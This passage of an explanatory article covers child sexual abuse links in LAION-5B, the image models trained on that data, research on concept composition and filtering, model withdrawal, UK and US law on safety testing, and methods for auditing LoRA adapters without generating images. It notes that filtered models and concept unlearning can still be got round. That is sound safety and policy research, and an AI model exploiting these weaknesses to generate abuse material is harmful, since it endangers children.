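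Abuse images are also so rare in a dataset like LAION-5B that even an accurate classifier would raise mostly false alarms. Suppose the dataset contained 2,236 of them, and a classifier caught 90 percent and wrongly flagged one harmless image in a thousand. It would flag nearly 5.9 million images, of which about 2,000 would be abuse images. LAION could delete every flagged entry, having already discarded 65 million entries to disguise the matched links, but reviewing them by hand would be a huge task.

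The classifier is free, but OpenAI's terms require an organisation to have a way to examine flagged content and report it to NCMEC before it gets access, as ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) explains. LAION cleaned its dataset without any contact with the images, so a search for unlisted material would need a partner that can lawfully download and look at them, as C3P did with NudeNet.

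## What can be done about models trained on the original dataset

Cleaning LAION-5B did not change the image generators already trained on it, because a trained model runs without its dataset. Training repeatedly adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, in response to batches of images. Each parameter reflects a great many images, so a developer cannot simply subtract what one image contributed.

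### Which models used the data

The main concern is Stable Diffusion 1.5, an open-weight model that anyone can download, run and retrain. ABC News described it as lightly filtered and reported that, according to the Stanford study, it was the most popular model for making explicit images. Stability AI, the company behind most versions of Stable Diffusion, told 404 Media that another company, Runway ML, had released version 1.5. Stability AI said that it had trained its own models on a filtered subset of LAION-5B, then trained them further to reduce remaining unwanted behaviour. It also filters prompts and images on its own platform. In its statement, the company did not say whether the filtered subset still contained any of the links Thiel had found.

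The developers of Stable Diffusion 2.x used LAION's p_unsafe scores to exclude the images most likely to be sexual from the training data. This probably excluded many of the abuse images too, since most of them scored above 0.95, but how many depends on the cut-off. Later work found that these models could still produce sexually explicit images, according to *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* by Creţu and colleagues.

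Google replied that no version of Imagen after the unreleased first one had used LAION data. Imagen's developers had audited LAION-400M before anyone counted the abuse images. According to the Stanford report, they found pornography, racist slurs and harmful stereotypes, and judged the dataset unfit for public use.

### Whether the abuse images mattered

A model can often combine things it learned from separate images in ways it never saw, an ability called concept composition. A model that has learned from both pornography and ordinary photographs of children might therefore be able to produce abuse images without having seen any. If so, retraining on a dataset without CSAM would leave much of the danger in place.

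The Stanford report said the amount of CSAM did not necessarily mean that the material "drastically influences" a model's output beyond what the model can already produce by combining separately learned concepts, but that "it likely does still exert influence". A Thorn case study published by Partnership on AI (2024) calls Stable Diffusion 1.5 a "uniquely high risk", partly because its training data contained CSAM and partly because that data mixed explicit images of adults with harmless images of children.

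A direct test would compare two models that differ only in whether their training data included abuse images. Researchers cannot lawfully run it, because they would have to possess the images and then try to generate more. They have used harmless stand-ins instead.

Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, trained models on photographs of celebrities. Some showed people with blond hair and others showed people wearing glasses, but none showed both. The models still generated blond people wearing glasses, provided there was enough training data of each kind.

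Creţu and colleagues tested whether removing children from the training images stops a model from generating children in combination with another concept. They used "a child wearing glasses" as a stand-in for abuse material. They filtered children out of two collections of captioned images and trained new models on the rest, although some children remained because even the best detector misses some. Human raters then judged whether the generated pictures showed a child wearing glasses and how old the child looked.

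The researchers measured protection by the number of attempts a user would need. If one attempt succeeds with probability *r*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ. When *r* is small, halving it roughly doubles the number of attempts needed. With the filtered models, at most 12 attempts were enough to produce the combination with high probability, although the children looked at least six years older than those from unfiltered models. Creţu and colleagues concluded that current filtering gives limited protection to closed models, which users can reach only through a company's service. Even perfect filtering would not protect open-weight models, because users can retrain them.

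Kale and colleagues showed that a model can combine two concepts without any examples of the combination. In the filtering study, a model could still do so after most examples of one concept were removed. But glasses and hair colour are simple visual features, and combining sexual content with children may be easier or harder for a model. Neither experiment measured how much real abuse images in the training data add, for example by making the output more realistic. Creţu told CISPA, the German cybersecurity research centre where she works, that the field needs "better proxies" for illegal capabilities.

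My reading of such evidence would be too strong if it treated the abuse images as irrelevant.

The people in the abuse images also have an interest in removal, whatever the answer to the causal question. Dan Sexton, the IWF's chief technology officer, told 404 Media that for a child whose abuse images have circulated, "excluding it anywhere on the internet, including datasets, is massive". Lloyd Richardson of C3P expected victims to be disgusted, but not surprised, that their images were linked in LAION-5B. The duplicates that troubled Thiel remain a concern for particular victims even if composition accounts for most of what a model can do.

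### Withdrawing the models

Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face on 29 August 2024, the day before Thiel called for such "tainted models" to be withdrawn. Runway called the removal a "planned deprecation" of research models and code that nobody was actively maintaining. According to ABC News, David Evan Harris, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, had asked Runway days earlier why the model was still public. The timing suggests that his question had some effect, though Runway did not mention it in its explanation.

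The removal did not end the model's use. Thorn's case study, published that November, reported that offenders were still using models built on it. *Evaluation without Generation* (Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues, 2026) used it as one of three base models in its tests. Copies therefore still exist, and Runway cannot recall them. Withdrawal is still worthwhile because it takes little effort and makes new developers less likely to build on the model without knowing its history. It does little to stop people who already have a copy or are determined to find one.

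The amount of AI-generated CSAM has kept growing. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports that the IWF identified 6,310 AI-generated abuse images in the first half of 2026, 40 percent more than the 4,512 it found in all of 2025. The IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026) gives a 2025 total of 8,029 images and videos. These figures cover material from any generator, so they do not show how much LAION-5B contributed. They are a better guide to scale than NCMEC's AI-related reports because IWF analysts assess the images themselves, whereas most of the NCMEC reports came from Amazon's scan of its training data.

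### Safeguards at hosting sites

Sites that host models can refuse harmful ones. Hugging Face and similar platforms generally prohibit models that can produce CSAM, but Kale and colleagues note that enforcement varies. Much of the work concerns adapters, small add-on files that specialise a base model in a subject or style. They are usually made with low-rank adaptation (LoRA). CivitAI, a site for sharing image models, has reported hundreds of thousands of new adapters in one month, too many for staff to examine by hand.

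CivitAI also uses concept unlearning in its own image generator, which means changing a model's parameters so that it behaves more as if it had never learned a given concept. Unlike the other remedies here, this alters an existing model instead of replacing or removing it. However, it protects only the altered copy, and several studies have found weaknesses in it when users have the model's parameters. CivitAI still relies on users and outside organisations to report harmful uploads, according to Suriyakumar and colleagues.

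In *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) introduces a protocol it published with Thorn, which sets out practical steps for developers and hosting services. Such steps work best before a model spreads. Filters on a company's own servers, like those Stability AI described, do not apply to a copy running on someone else's computer.

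### Retraining and ordered deletion

A developer could instead train a replacement on Re-LAION-5B. The new model would not be trained on the victims' pictures, except any that the cleaning missed. But it could still generate abuse material by combining what it learned from legal adult images and from photographs of children, especially if it were trained on the "research" version, which keeps most of the legal adult material. The "research-safe" version removes most sexual images and is the better starting point, although experience with Stable Diffusion 2.x shows that filtering by score does not completely remove the capability.

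Thorn and the nonprofit All Tech Is Human recommend removing children from any dataset that contains adult sexual content. Companies including OpenAI, Meta and Google have pledged to follow their recommendations. However, Creţu and colleagues found that filtering out children also made their models worse at generating harmless subjects such as playgrounds. An earlier research model was trained on no pictures of people at all. Its developers could not get it to generate any pictures of people, but few users would accept that limit in a general image generator.

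Regulators can also order a company to delete a model. The US Federal Trade Commission calls this algorithm disgorgement, and had used it in five cases by December 2023 against companies that built models on improperly obtained data. 404 Media describes two that involved children's privacy, one over Amazon Alexa voice recordings and the other over a weight-loss app. Such an order can work well when the company holds the only copy of the model. With an open-weight model, the order could stop the company from distributing or profiting from it, but would not delete copies held by others.

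### Why testing is legally difficult

Developers normally test a model for dangerous abilities by prompting it and inspecting the output. In the United States, intentionally generating CSAM is illegal even for a safety test, so developers either test harmless stand-ins or don't test for this ability. Tech Policy Press' *How Congress Could Stifle the Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* reports that no federal protection exists for companies or researchers who want to test whether models can generate CSAM. Kale and colleagues find that only law enforcement is allowed to generate the material, and that police often lack the money or expertise to assess models. Hotlines such as NCMEC are allowed to hold abuse images but not to test models by generating them.

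The law gives US developers much more freedom to screen training data than to test what a model can generate. They may obtain hash lists from organisations such as NCMEC and compare them with their data, though they generally need a hotline or law enforcement partner for any work with the images themselves.

Britain has started to change its rules on testing AI models for CSAM. Hanson (2025), a Home Office minister, wrote in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* that existing law blocked companies from this testing or exposed them to serious legal risk. The government proposed letting ministers make regulations that give a legal defence to testers whom a minister has authorised. Those testers could include AI developers and charities such as the IWF, according to the UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*. Testers could not use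 the defence until ministers had made the regulations and authorised them.

The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* also makes it an offence, punishable by up to five years in prison, to make, adapt, possess or supply a "CSA image-generator". The definition covers things "made or adapted for use for creating, or facilitating the creation of" child abuse images. An adapter trained for that purpose clearly fits. A general model such as Stable Diffusion 1.5 probably does not, because its developers made it for other uses, even though its training data contained CSAM. A hosting provider that stores a user's upload commits no offence if it did not know what the file was and promptly removes it on finding out.

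The Act became law on 29 April 2026, but only certain provisions took effect on 29 June, according to *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a briefing by the law firm DWF. In August the official text still listed the image-generator offence as not in force.

The IWF (2026) was still urging action in the European Union when it published its half-year figures in October. LAION argues that EU privacy law requires holders to erase the images. That argument applies to stored files, but it is much less clear that the same duty covers a trained model, which does not store its training images as files.

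### Auditing models without generating images

Suriyakumar and colleagues, from MIT, Boston University and Thorn, developed a way to examine adapters that avoids the legal problem. These image generators make a picture by starting from random noise and removing it in steps. The method, Gaussian probing, feeds random noise to a base model with the adapter attached and records the activity in some of the model's internal layers at each step. It uses no prompt and never converts the result into a picture.

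The program averages these recordings over the steps to get a response *H* for each noise sample. It then averages the responses to *m* samples, (*H*₁ + *H*₂ + … + *H*ₘ) / *m*, to get a numerical signature of how the adapted model behaves. A classifier trained on labelled adapters uses this signature to predict whether a new adapter was trained on abuse material.

The researchers tested the method on about 1,000 ordinary and adult-content adapters from CivitAI and on 126 adapters specialised for CSAM, which stayed with organisations authorised to hold them. The classifiers identified all 126. For two of the three base models, they wrongly flagged under 1 percent of the ordinary adapters. For the third, FLUX.1-dev, they flagged 4.2 percent, possibly because security and computing limits restricted that test to four noise samples instead of 512.

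WebWire's *New method aims to keep kids safe from illegal AI-generated content*, which carries MIT's July 2026 press release, calls the method 100 percent accurate at identifying the CSAM adapters. That is correct for the test but is weak evidence of how the method would perform in regular use. Only 18 of the adapters were for Stable Diffusion 1.5, and a perfect score on 18 examples is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 15 percent. Suriyakumar and colleagues caution against reading the results as near-perfect detection.

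A site that screened 100,000 harmless adapters a month with a 1 percent false alarm rate would also wrongly flag 1,000 of them, and its staff could not lawfully generate images to check doubtful cases. The method is therefore most useful for holding uploads until someone has checked their origin and description or passed them to an authorised organisation.

A second method needs even less computing power. *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (2026) describes a signature computed from the adapter file alone, without running the model. A program extracts the main direction of each set of changes in the file and joins these directions into one list. The researchers could tell from this list what kind of subject an adapter had learned, across several datasets and base models.

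Both methods examine adapters, but LAION-5B's abuse images were used to train base models. Suriyakumar and colleagues leave open whether such an audit could work on a base model alone, where researchers would have far fewer labelled examples. For now, a site deciding whether to host Stable Diffusion 1.5 has to rely on what is known about its training data.
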